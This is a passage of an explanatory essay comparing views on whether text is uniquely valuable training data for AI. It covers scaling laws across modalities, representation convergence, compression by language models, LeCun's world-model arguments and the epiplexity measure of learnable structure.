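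The four authors share the digestion view's main premise, that a model's knowledge comes from what people have already found out, but they use it to argue that models are limited. People, especially young children, discover how the world works by trying things and seeing what happens. A model trained on a fixed collection of text gets no such feedback, so Farrell describes it as a way to pass on culture more than a way to make discoveries. He adds that children are better than language models at finding new causal relationships.

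This limit is more convincing for pretraining than for everything built on top of it. A model that proves a new theorem has discovered something without needing contact with the physical world. Reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check also gives a model feedback on its own attempts, which is part of what Farrell says is missing. The line between passing on ideas and discovering them is also not very sharp in people. In Henrich's account, many inventions are new combinations of ideas learned from others, and Farrell agrees that models could add a lot of value by combining cultural material in new ways. The limit is most plausible for questions that nobody can answer without an experiment, such as whether an untested compound is toxic.

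### Communication and thought

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in *Nature* in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication, not the medium in which people think. They cite brain imaging showing that the regions that respond to language are largely inactive while people do sums or solve logic puzzles. They also point out that some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language to brain damage, can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what other people believe. Xie and Alanwar's 2026 review, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, also notes this. If thinking doesn't happen in words, a large collection of words is not a recording of thinking, and Levine's talk of scanning brains looks wrong.

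A defender of the digestion view can accept all of this. The view requires that people put the results of their thinking into words, whether or not the thinking itself took place in words. We would also expect a system that evolved for communication to carry accumulated knowledge. Fedorenko and her co-authors themselves describe language as a powerful way to transmit culture.

The objection is stronger against the claim that text exposes the steps of human thought. If those steps aren't verbal, the writer composed even a careful derivation afterwards, for a reader, and may have left out what led to the answer. Such a derivation can still teach a method that works, as textbooks do. But a model trained on it would learn how people explain a solution, which could differ from how they found it.

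Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an entry number in a codebook that speaker and listener share. "Car" is a very short message because the listener already knows what cars are like, and the word itself doesn't contain that knowledge. This creates a further difficulty for a model that has only text, which must reconstruct the codebook from how the entries relate to each other. The experiments with blind people suggest that much of it can be reconstructed this way, though those people had other senses to help them.

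### A laser that nobody built from the papers

The sociologist Harry Collins found a case in which written knowledge was not enough even for experts. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. Collins interviewed scientists at British laboratories that were trying to build their own, and published the results in 1974. No laboratory had succeeded using written sources alone. Every laboratory with a working laser had been in personal contact with people who had already built one, and advice from a go-between who had not built one didn't help.

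Collins took this as evidence of tacit knowledge, which people use but do not or cannot put into words. For example, the lead between a capacitor and an electrode had to be short, but a circuit diagram doesn't show wire length, and at first the builders themselves didn't know that it mattered. Scientists who copied a working laser got the length right without realizing it.

This is a problem for the digestion view because the physicists failed despite having everything a model trained on their papers would have, plus years of laboratory experience. The best reply is that much of the missing knowledge could be written down, even though it hadn't been. Once someone noticed that the wire mattered, a single sentence could pass it on. Some scientists also kept details from their rivals, so some of the gaps came from secrecy rather than the limits of language. The internet also contains much that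 1970s journals did not, such as forum threads in which people work out why a device won't start.

The reply works for the wire, but not for skills that depend on a trained body. Morgan's tutors could tell a learner to strike near the edge of the flint, and learners remembered that advice fairly well. Even so, their technique had fallen almost to the level of untaught beginners by the fifth person in the chain.

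## The case that text is one kind of data among several

People who hold the parity view can accept that text carries the knowledge of many generations, but they doubt that this is why text models became so capable. Any large body of data contains traces of whatever produced it, and a model has to learn those traces to predict the data well, whether the data is text or images. On this view, text models have done better so far for practical reasons, and models trained on other data should catch up.

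### One formula for text, pictures, video and sums

The first broad evidence for parity came from OpenAI in the year of GPT-3, its first very large language model. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, asked whether the regular fall in loss was peculiar to text. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on web images, video, images paired with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. For text they used the results from GPT-3. The same formula fitted everything:

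L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here x is either the number of parameters or the computing power used in training. L∞ is the floor on the loss, like E in the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues. The constant x₀ sets the scale, and the exponent α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as x grows. The last column below gives a different exponent, for how fast the best model size grows with computing power.

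| Training data | α for model size | α for computing power | Growth of best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.73 |
| Images, 8 by 8 pixels | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Images, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Images predicted from captions | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Video | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

Ten times as much computing power cuts the loss on text by about 10%, and the reducible part of the loss on video by about 28%. Text appears to improve the most slowly of all the data types, partly because the researchers could not estimate its irreducible loss. They fitted its total loss instead, and including the irreducible part makes improvement look slower.

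The team found stronger evidence for the parity view when it took models that had only learned to predict pixels and trained them further to name what was in a picture. Larger models did better at this, even at sizes where the loss on pixels had almost stopped falling. Predicting raw images had evidently taught them something about objects.

The study is now dated. It used about 100 hours of video, in frames of 64 by 64 pixels. It found a shared exponent of about 0.7 for the best model size, but the corrected constants that Besiroglu and colleagues found for text imply about 0.51. The general power-law form has held up better. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) reports power laws for image models of up to two billion parameters, with exponents of 0.13 and 0.16 in computing power for two versions of the loss.

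Recent theory also gives the parity view some support. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts how fast loss falls as a model gets more Wikipedia text. It derives an exponent of about 0.141 from two measured statistics of the text, without using what the words mean or who wrote them. Someone who holds the digestion view can reply that text has those statistics because people wrote it. A shared formula for loss also doesn't solve the main puzzle, which is why video models followed the curve without becoming broadly capable.

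### Do vision models and language models end up alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) takes the parity view further by proposing that the internal representations of networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same statistical model of reality. In Levine's use of Plato's cave, the shadows that language models see come from human minds, whereas for Huh and colleagues a photograph and a sentence are both shadows of one world, and a good enough learner could recover that world from either.

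Their argument starts from a learner that judges two things to be similar if they tend to occur together. Under certain conditions, the similarity it learns for a and b is

log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant

which is high when seeing b makes a much more likely than usual, as with a beach and the sea. If every event in the world produced exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, pictures and sentences would occur together in the same proportions, and both learners would arrive at the same similarities. Colour gives a small illustration. Huh and colleagues worked out which colours are alike from how they occur together in images, and compared the result with what language models learn from words. Both came out roughly like human colour perception.

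If this were true in general, the choice of data would affect only the efficiency of training. Huh and colleagues even suggest that there should be a conversion ratio between pixels and words for training a language model.

To test the idea, the researchers took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. A vision model turned each image into a vector, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each image, the researchers found the ten other images with the closest vectors and the ten other captions closest to its own, then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared on both lists. The score is the average share in common, from 0 to 1, and chance would give about 0.01. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours out of ten, and the researchers left open whether that counts as strong alignment.

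Later tests have narrowed the claim. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), the match collapsed when the material's meaning changed but hardly moved when only its appearance did, so the models do seem to share something about content. Gröger, Wen and Brbić pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that wide and deep networks can score as similar by chance. They shuffled the pairs to measure how high unrelated representations would score, then corrected for that baseline. After the correction, similarity in the overall layout of the vectors largely disappeared, but the overlap between near neighbours remained.

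*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports the most damaging result. With only 1,024 candidates, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When the team enlarged the pool to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. With a large pool, both models may still recognise a car, but the vision model might match its photograph to another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make. The overlap stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew with the pool to cover the nearest one percent of candidates.

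Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer drew closer to vision models as their scores on reasoning tests rose. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced much of this to poor captions. With careful descriptions, the correlation between a language model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam and its alignment with a vision model was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 when they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Scores on arithmetic word problems did not correlate significantly with alignment. Overlap between vision and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But this team also used pools of 1,024, so the objection about fine detail still stands.

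The shared broad categories still matter, because some of the vision models in these tests learned from pictures without captions or labels. Xie and Alanwar note that such training now matches training with language. A network can therefore partly do for itself the first thing the witness to the falling cup did, which was to abstract. But people chose what to photograph, and a vision model that can group cars together is still far from being able to reason about them.

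### Compressing pictures with a model trained on text

If training teaches a network to find patterns in general, a network trained on one kind of data should also be able to find patterns in another. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested this by using language models to shrink files without losing any information.

Any model that predicts can compress data through a method called arithmetic coding, and better predictions produce smaller files. A symbol to which the model gave a probability of one half takes one bit to store, one with a probability of a quarter takes two bits, and one with a probability of about a thousandth takes ten. A receiver with the same model can reverse the process exactly.

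The team used Chinchilla, which had trained on web pages, books and code. They cut photographs into grey patches of 2,048 pixels, cut recorded speech into pieces of 2,048 bytes, and gave the model one piece at a time. It compressed the image patches to 43.4% of their size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, a standard format for images, reached 58.5%, and FLAC, a standard format for sound, reached 30.3%. (Those are the figures in the abstract. The paper's main table gives 48.0% and 21.0% for the same model, which still beats both formats.)

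Chinchilla had no training on pictures or sound, apart from stray files people may have pasted into web pages as text. It had to pick up the regularities of each piece from the bytes it had already seen, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar values. It could not compress random data. So training on text had made the model good at spotting patterns outside text too, which fits the parity view's idea of a general learner.

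Training on text was not enough to produce this skill, because the much smaller models that the team trained only on Wikipedia made the images and speech larger, in some cases more than doubling their size. Either the larger model's size or its more varied text must have made the difference. A model can also do well on the test by learning fairly shallow regularities, since it can predict the next pixel in a small grey patch without identifying the patch as part of a dog. And the test only measures how well a model trained on text compresses images and speech, not how well an equally large model trained on images compresses text.

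These percentages leave out the size of the model. To unpack one gigabyte of pictures, the receiver needs a copy of Chinchilla, whose parameters take up 140 gigabytes. With the model included, the compressed images come to 14,048% of their original size and the speech to 14,021%. Counting the model prevents anyone from hiding the pictures inside the decompression program and sending nothing. The pictures were new to Chinchilla, so the lower figures are a fair measure of how well it adapts, but they are not evidence that it learned a short description of what images are like. On the table's figures, it would have to compress about 1.3 terabytes of image patches before the total, including the model, fell below PNG's.

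Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, then looked for models small enough to beat standard compression formats even when the model's own size counts toward the compressed total. They trained networks on 165 gigabytes of text, images or sound, or on mixtures of them, and tested each on new data of all three kinds. The networks beat the standard formats on the kinds of data they had trained on, but not on other kinds. Sound, for example, shrank to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. The same design learned each kind of data well, as the parity view predicts, but at this size nothing general carried over from one kind to another.

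### Learning a rule from a video

More recent evidence comes from agents, which are models that act on a computer or through a robot. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 160 tasks with arbitrary rules, such as rewriting a draft message in a particular letter case. Each agent learned the rule either from a written description or from a video of someone following it without stating it. Agents without the rule succeeded at most 8% of the time.

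On the 110 computer tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 81.8% of the time whether it was given the rule as text or as video. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 75.5% of the time with text and 77.3% with video. The other four agents all did better with text, by an average of 6.1 percentage points. In a smaller set of tasks, these weaker agents succeeded 84.6% of the time with video when the test repeated the recorded situation, but only 46.2% when the details changed, because they had copied the actions and missed the rule. Across the agents, text helped most when the rule was a criterion that a viewer has to infer, such as which items to select.

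This suggests that the advantage of text shrinks as models improve, as we would expect if the parity view were right. But the experiment tests how agents learn a new rule after training, and all six had already been trained on large amounts of text. An agent that already has the concept of capital letters needs only a hint from the video. Defenders of the digestion view can say that the agents learned the concepts from text and the video only showed them which one to use. The agents also saw selected still frames, so they did not have to deal with continuous motion.

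The robot tasks were much harder, whatever the form of the rule. The two best agents completed between 24% and 28% of them. In one set of trials, GPT-6 Astra identified the rule from video 98% of the time but carried it out in about 20% of runs.

### Why text might have come first anyway

Those who see text as one kind of data among several still have to explain its early lead. Several possible explanations have nothing to do with the human thinking behind the text, and researchers could test most of them directly.

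Text is already made of discrete symbols, which suit a model whose outputs come from a fixed vocabulary. Discreteness alone can't make text special, because Henighan and colleagues also split images and video into discrete tokens, though their models were small by today's standards. Training on program-generated strings would be a cleaner test of whether discreteness is enough.

A fixed vocabulary also allows a model to compute exact likelihoods, which video models that predict vectors don't do. To test whether this explains text's lead, researchers could train two models on the same clips with the same computing power, one predicting codes from a fixed vocabulary with exact probabilities and the other predicting vectors, and test both on the same visual puzzles. If likelihoods are the explanation, the first model should score much higher.

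Storage is another possible explanation for why vision models lag behind text models. Xie and Alanwar put a word at a few bytes and a photograph at a few hundred thousand, so a disk that holds 27 billion words has room for only about half a million photographs. A laboratory could test whether this held vision back by giving a video model as many separate scenes as a text model has documents, regardless of expense, and seeing whether the gap closes. But storage is a doubtful alternative to the digestion view, since a word takes so little space largely because speakers and writers have already done the compressing.

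Companies may also have put more effort into text because customers would pay for help with writing and programming. Economists could test this indirectly by comparing fields. Firms have had good reasons to pay for models of road scenes and medical scans, so if demand is what matters, those models should have become broader as spending on them rose. Huh and colleagues mention related social causes for why models might be growing alike. They note that researchers tend to aim for systems that reason like people, and that some designs succeed because they happen to suit the available chips, which is known as the "hardware lottery".

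The simplest explanation is that text models were trained with more computing power. In the 2020 comparison, the language models were much larger than any that Henighan and colleagues trained on other data. The computing power used in training is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a larger model uses more of it even when the token counts are equal. A fair comparison would match both parameters and tokens, and use tests that require no words.

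Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues came close to such a trial. They trained text, image and sound models of the same design on the same number of bytes, and all the models gave exact likelihoods. Training on text gave no special advantage on unfamiliar data. But the largest model had only about 20 million parameters, and the study measured only compression. Repeating the experiment with models the size of Chinchilla, and testing planning and reasoning, would be a harder test of the parity view.

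## The case that text is too thin a record of the world

People who hold the grounding view think text leaves out so much of the world that no amount of it could produce general intelligence. Yann LeCun has argued this for years and now runs a company based on the idea. According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, then left and raised a reported $1 billion for the company, AMI. It builds models that are meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does.

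### A toddler's 115 terabytes

LeCun's best-known argument is a piece of arithmetic. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), reported his latest version in November:

Text: 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

Sight: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

Yann LeCun compares the text used to train the largest language models with what a child has seen by the age of four. The text is nearly all that anyone can get publicly, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read it. LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second to the brain. Over a four-year-old's waking hours, that adds up to about 100 terabytes, which is also his rounded figure for the text. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

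In an earlier version of this comparison, from the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), LeCun counted 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each and estimated that the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, which gave the child about 50 times as much data as the model. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a set of notes on that conversation, compared his figure with another estimate of about two megabytes a second for both eyes. LeCun now uses the lower rate, and training sets have grown, so the child now gets only between 1.3 and 1.9 times as much data. His conclusion hasn't changed, which suggests it never depended much on the calculation.

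### From bytes to things learned

Most visual data repeat what came a moment before. A baby who stares at a bedroom ceiling for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes of visual data, as many bytes as 2.4 billion tokens of text, but learns almost nothing after the first minute. Compressed at the rate that Apple's VideoFlexTok achieves on low-resolution video, a child's four years of visual data would take up about 8 gigabytes instead of 115 terabytes. Text compresses much less. A model that predicts text as well as Chinchilla could compress the training text to roughly an eighth of its size, which is still more than 7 terabytes.

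On those figures, the text is about a thousand times larger than the child's visual experience. This understates the child's experience, because the video method discards detail while the text method loses nothing. But estimates range from nearly twice as much visual data as text to a thousand times as much text as visual data, so counting bytes can't settle how much there is to learn.

Fridman raised a similar objection with LeCun, that language is already compressed. LeCun agreed, but argued that this makes text worse for training. A self-supervised learner can learn only if the parts of its data are related to each other. Visual data has far more of this redundancy than text, so LeCun expects a learner to find more structure in it.

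LeCun is right that nothing can be learned from random data, which have no redundancy. But little can be learned from the bedroom ceiling either, and it is almost totally redundant. The value of data depends on how many regularities a learner can find and use again elsewhere, which researchers have only recently begun to measure. LeCun's rule also implies that video should have been easier to learn from than text, yet in the same interview he called years of attempts to learn by reconstructing images and video a "complete failure". He blames the training method, not the data.

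Sensory data alone can't be sufficient either. LeCun often points out that cats understand the physical world better than any language model, despite having no language. But a cat that has been awake for 16,000 hours has also seen a great deal and still can't do algebra. Children differ from cats in the brains they start with and in what other people tell them.

### Growing up without sight

A child blind from birth receives none of the 115 terabytes and still grows up intelligent. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* also records LeCun's closest answer to this, that touch has "a similar bandwidth" to vision and hearing has a little less. If so, blind children still get plenty of data, but they lose more than a third of what the three senses supply, and nobody finds a matching loss in their ability to reason.

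Big Think raises the harder case of Helen Keller, who understood words such as "cloud", "birdsong" and "red" although she could neither see nor hear. It attributes this to words getting part of their meaning from other words, which is how a language model would have to learn them. But Keller could see and hear for her first 19 months, and she kept her sense of touch. No human case can show what language would teach someone with no senses, because people need at least one sense to learn language.

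Blindness therefore refutes the byte-count argument but not the grounding view, whose holders can reply that a blind child still moves about, handles things and finds out what happens. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad distinguishes two versions of the Turing test, which requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person. A machine can pass the first through words alone. To pass the second, it must also match what people can do with their bodies. Harnad thinks words get their grounding only from this bodily ability, especially its motor side.

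LeCun doesn't quite agree. He told Fridman that babies learn mostly by observation in their first months, when they can hardly affect the world. If LeCun is right, a model could learn a great deal from recorded video, whereas on Harnad's account more cameras would not help a machine that never acts.

### Where words run out

LeCun has a better argument than the arithmetic. Suppose he wants to get from his office in New York to Paris. He has to reach the airport and catch a plane. Reaching the airport breaks down into getting up from his chair, taking the lift down to the street and finding a taxi. He accepts that a language model can plan the higher levels, because people have written about them. The lowest level consists of the millisecond-by-millisecond muscle movements for standing up, which nobody can put into words.

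According to this argument, text fails because it lacks certain knowledge, no matter how much text there is. Support comes from the British physicists who couldn't build a laser from published papers and the beginners who needed a tutor to adjust their grip on a flint. The argument also explains why, as LeCun often mentions, machines can pass the bar exam but can't learn to drive in 20 hours the way a teenager can.

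LeCun sometimes overstates his case. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him as calling language models "completely useless" for signals such as video and industrial sensor readings. That is too strong, because in the ICLWorld trials GPT-6 Astra could nearly always work out a robot task's rule from video. But it seldom managed to carry the rule out, and LeCun's argument predicts that gap between knowing and doing. His 2024 remark that language models "can't really reason" is even harder to defend now that AI systems have proved open problems in mathematics.

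### What people say and what happens

Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objects more to what language models predict than to how much data they have. He told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that they learn to predict what a person would say, whereas a model of the world would predict what will happen. For example, a model that reads a thousand accounts of cups sliding off tables learns what witnesses write, while an agent that tilts a table can see whether the cup slides and correct its prediction if it was wrong.

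What happens affects what people say, so a model can learn about the world by predicting their reports, such as the melting point a chemist writes down in Yudkowsky's example. Sutton's criticism is strongest where nobody has reported what happened, or where everyone repeats the same mistake. Reinforcement learning does let a model learn from some consequences of its answers, but a computer can check a proof much more easily than a recipe.

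Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of the ImageNet picture collection, argued in a November 2025 essay that language models lack spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive, imagine and act in three-dimensional space. She also argued that human thought grew out of this ability. One of her examples is the structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick worked out partly by building physical models until the pieces fitted. They also relied on chemistry and other people's X-ray measurements, so the example shows that spatial reasoning can be indispensable to a discovery, but not that it comes before everything else. Li co-founded World Labs, a company that builds models of three-dimensional worlds.

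In The Gradient, Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, questions whether language models have learned about the world. Researchers had trained a network on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that they could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. Others took this as evidence that predicting symbols leads a network to model whatever produced them. Spiegel argues that Othello is a special case because the moves fully determine the state of the board. People can play the whole game with pen and paper, unlike a physical task such as sweeping a floor. The network had also learned shortcuts that fail in some games, such as treating one square as empty if it hadn't been played before a certain other square.

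Spiegel suspects that language models work by similar shortcuts. People reject "The fridge is in the apple" because they know that fridges are bigger than apples. A model could reject it with a special grammar rule that allows "the apple" before "is in the fridge" but not "the fridge" before "is in the apple". It would need such a rule for every pair of things, and Spiegel thinks a large enough collection of text makes that possible.

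A model could perhaps memorize the size comparison for every pair of nouns, but this would be wasteful. Ten thousand nouns form almost 100 million ordered pairs, while a model that stored a rough size for each noun could give the same answers with only 10,000 numbers. Models have far too little capacity to memorize most of their training text, so training should favour storing the sizes, and a list of sizes is already a small piece of knowledge about the world. Spiegel's argument is stronger for knowledge that no such list would contain, such as how to untie a knot.

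### Inherited or earned

The grounding view and the digestion view share more than their holders usually admit. LeCun says that predicting the next word works because language is "already to some level abstract" and has already dropped much of what nobody could predict. Levine would say the same. Spiegel likewise describes human concepts as the product of hundreds of thousands of years of refinement, of which a model sees only the end result. LeCun (2025) also gives a different reason in slides for a talk, writing that generative prediction "only works for text and other discrete modalities", which attributes its success to the format of text rather than to the people who wrote it.

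They disagree about whether a machine can take over these concepts or has to develop them again through experience. Spiegel thinks a model trained on finished concepts learns to copy them without learning to form new ones. In the essay Spiegel quotes, Sutton asked for agents that discover as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered".

But people inherit most of their concepts too. LeCun told Fridman that most people don't invent their plans, and that someone who had never heard of aeroplanes could not work out how to get to Paris. Schools would achieve very little if people could only use abstractions they had rediscovered for themselves. Experience seems to matter most for skills and for questions that nobody has answered yet. This claim is narrower than LeCun's and has better evidence behind it.

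A milder version of the grounding view is that text is an inefficient way to learn about the world. *LLMs are stuck in Plato's cave* asks readers to imagine waking with no knowledge of anything and having to predict the next item in a list of meaningless numbers. With enough data, they might notice that the number for "elephant" often appears near the number for "big". The essay accepts that a model could in principle learn about elephants this way, but argues that it could learn much more efficiently from a picture. Most people who hold the digestion view could agree with that.

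### Predicting without the details

LeCun wants machines to form their own abstractions. He explained to Manyika that nobody knows how to assign useful probabilities to all the possible next frames of a video. If a camera pans across a room, a model can predict a wall and perhaps a lamp, but not the exact texture of the carpet. A model that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on such details.

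His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network called an encoder, E, turns a complete clip y into a list of numbers, and does the same for a damaged copy x in which part of the clip is hidden. A second network, the predictor P, tries to work out the first list from the second. In a simple form, training reduces the distance

‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

Because the target is the encoder's summary and not the pixels, the encoder can leave out whatever it can't predict. For the falling cup, it might keep the position of the cup and the tilt of the table but drop the grain of the wood. But the encoder can also easily make the distance zero by giving the same output for every clip, in which case it learns nothing. Much of the research on JEPA has gone into preventing this collapse.

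LeCun defines a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action (quoted in Brown University, 2026). In symbols, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), where s is the state, a is the action and t is the time. A machine with such a model can try out sequences of actions in it and choose the one predicted to end closest to its goal. Engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the 1960s, but they wrote f themselves from known physics, and LeCun wants a neural network to learn it.

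Sutton puts less weight on recorded data and would have agents learn continually from the results of their own actions. Spiegel suggests a single perception system for text, images and video, and a single action system for writing, moving and handling objects. He expects joining separately trained vision and language networks to fail, because each network has its own representation of each concept.

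### What would confirm or embarrass the view

LeCun calls current vision-language models a form of cheating, with language as a "crutch" for poor vision. A fair test of his view would leave language out at first. Researchers would train a model on video and actions alone, then see whether it could solve unfamiliar physical problems and learn a new skill in about the time a person needs. A harder test would be to then teach the model language. If experience is the foundation, the model should be able to learn from something like the tens of millions of words a young child hears, rather than trillions.

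*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...* (Cadot, 2026) describes a study posted in October in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero say they have shown that a small model trained on the right data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size. If they are right, this is good evidence that the right data can make up for size. It would not show that such a model can become broadly intelligent, which is the part of LeCun's claim that most people dispute.

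The view that text is too thin a record of the world would be weakened if models that started from text learned household work from a modest amount of robot practice, or if world models trained without language kept getting better at video but at nothing else. It would count against Sutton's position if a text-trained model predicted the results of new experiments as well as a model trained on the measurements themselves.

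People who hold this view would need to accept such tests in advance, because they could easily explain away the results afterwards. LeCun already says that systems that generate many answers and select the best are "no longer pure LLMs", so he can credit their successes to the additions. And since developers now train many models on images as well as text, his claim about text alone could be true without limiting anything they plan to build. He has made one prediction with a deadline. In the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, while still at Meta, he forecast a new paradigm for AI architectures within three to five years, so it should arrive by the end of 2030.

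## How much learnable structure text, images and video contain

LeCun's comparison of a child's eyesight with a language model's training text counted bytes, however repetitive they were. Shannon entropy, the standard measure of information since 1948, removes the repetition. If a source produces x with probability P(x), then seeing x conveys log₂ 1/P(x) bits, and the entropy is the average over everything the source might produce:

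H(X) = average of log₂ 1/P(X)

An hour of video of a bedroom ceiling has little entropy, apart from camera noise, because each frame is almost entirely predictable from the last. But high entropy doesn't mean there is much to learn, since random noise has the most entropy of all. A million fair coin flips have a million bits of entropy, the maximum for a million binary digits, yet a model trained on them would learn only that heads and tails are equally likely. A model could learn much more from English text stored in a million bits, even though the text has much less entropy.

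Another classical measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. It fails for a different reason, as it puts no limit on how long the program can run. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program that searched every line of play would eventually find the best strategy, so by this measure a perfect chess player contains almost no information. No real machine can complete that search, and AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules by playing against itself, used a network with tens of millions of parameters.

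### A program plus leftover surprise

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure that separates structure from noise and limits the learner's computing power. Imagine sending someone a dataset X in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a program P that gives a probability to every dataset that might have occurred, then a code that picks out the actual one, which takes log₂ 1/P(X) bits. A longer program is worth sending only if it shortens the second part by more than its own extra length. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one with the smallest total:

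|P*| + average of log₂ 1/P*(X)

The first term is the length of the program in bits. Finzi and colleagues call it epiplexity, S_T(X), the amount of structure that a learner with this much computing power can extract. The second is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), the part that stays unpredictable to that learner.

For coin flips, the best program assigns every sequence the same probability. This program is very short, so epiplexity is close to zero and nearly all the information is random. For the sequence 010101..., both the epiplexity and the random information are tiny. The time limit matters for a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from a random one. The string's Shannon entropy is at most the length of the seed. But Finzi and colleagues proved that its time-bounded entropy is nearly the full length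 of the string, and its epiplexity is close to a small constant, for any learner whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the string's length.

Epiplexity measures how much there is for a model to learn from data, not how easy the data are to learn. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026), which applies the idea to markets, points out that noise is hard to learn and repetition is easy, yet both score low, while data with rich structure can be hard to learn and score high. People who hold the digestion view usually describe text as unusually easy to learn from, which is a property epiplexity does not measure.

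### The area above the final loss

Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simplest method needs only the loss curve. As in the compression tests with Chinchilla, a model's loss on a new token is also the number of bits needed to encode it. If sender and receiver train identical models as the data arrive, the total number of bits sent is the sum of the losses during training, and at the end the receiver has both the data and the trained model. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the same data with the finished model gives an estimate of the information in the model.

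On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. The area is zero for noise, because the curve is flat, and small for repetitive data, because the curve drops at once. It is large only when the loss keeps falling for a long time.

For a very large model, the scaling law for loss reduces to

L(D) = E + (D/D₀)^(−b)

where D is the number of training tokens, E is the floor, D₀ sets the scale and b, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the loss falls. The area after D tokens is

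S = ∫₀ᴰ [L(u) − L(D)] du

= ∫₀ᴰ [(u/D₀)^(−b) − (D/D₀)^(−b)] du

= D₀^b × [D^(1−b)/(1−b) − D^(1−b)]

= b/(1−b) × D₀^b × D^(1−b)

The floor E cancels, so unpredictable detail adds nothing to the score. The score is in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms, and dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits.

With invented values of D₀ = 100 million and D = 1 trillion, setting b = 0.5 gives a score of 1 × 10⁴ × 10⁶ = 10¹⁰ nats, or about 1.8 gigabytes. Setting b = 0.25 gives ⅓ × 10² × 10⁹ = 3.3 × 10¹⁰ nats, or about 6 gigabytes. The slower curve scores more than three times as high because the model kept learning for longer, with its loss still 0.1 above the floor at the end, compared with 0.01 for the faster curve. A badly tuned training run would also produce a slow curve, so the estimate depends on the researchers having trained their networks about as well as possible.

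The subtraction is also a shortcut, since it never produces a compressed copy of the model. A stricter method, requential coding, produces one. A student model generates candidate training passages, and a teacher model trained on real data selects which ones the student trains on. A receiver with the same initial student and random seed can regenerate the candidates, so the sender transmits only the selections. These take few bits wherever student and teacher already agree, and the total measures how much information the student needed from the teacher. Finzi and colleagues found that the loss-curve estimate is typically several times larger, but that the two methods rank datasets similarly.

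### Web text, chess games and small images

Finzi and colleagues used the stricter method to compare web pages, records of online chess games and small images. They trained models of up to 160 million parameters, with a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations for each kind of data. The main text and appendix give the size of each dataset as five billion tokens, but a figure caption gives one billion. Five billion fits the budget better, because training the largest model on five billion tokens and then running it on another five billion takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

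Web text had the most structure, followed by chess and then images. The images had the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels. Structure was a tiny fraction of the total for all three.

The set-up was very different from what commercial models train on. Each text token was a single character. The images were greyscale and 32 by 32 pixels, and the model processed them row by row, with each pixel as one token. Five billion tokens therefore amounted to about five million images.

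Chess is the most interesting of the three for the dispute about text because a game record contains the results of human thought but none of the reasons for any move. Chess may rank above images because human decisions leave learnable structure in the record, or only because chess notation is a compact symbolic format without pixel noise.
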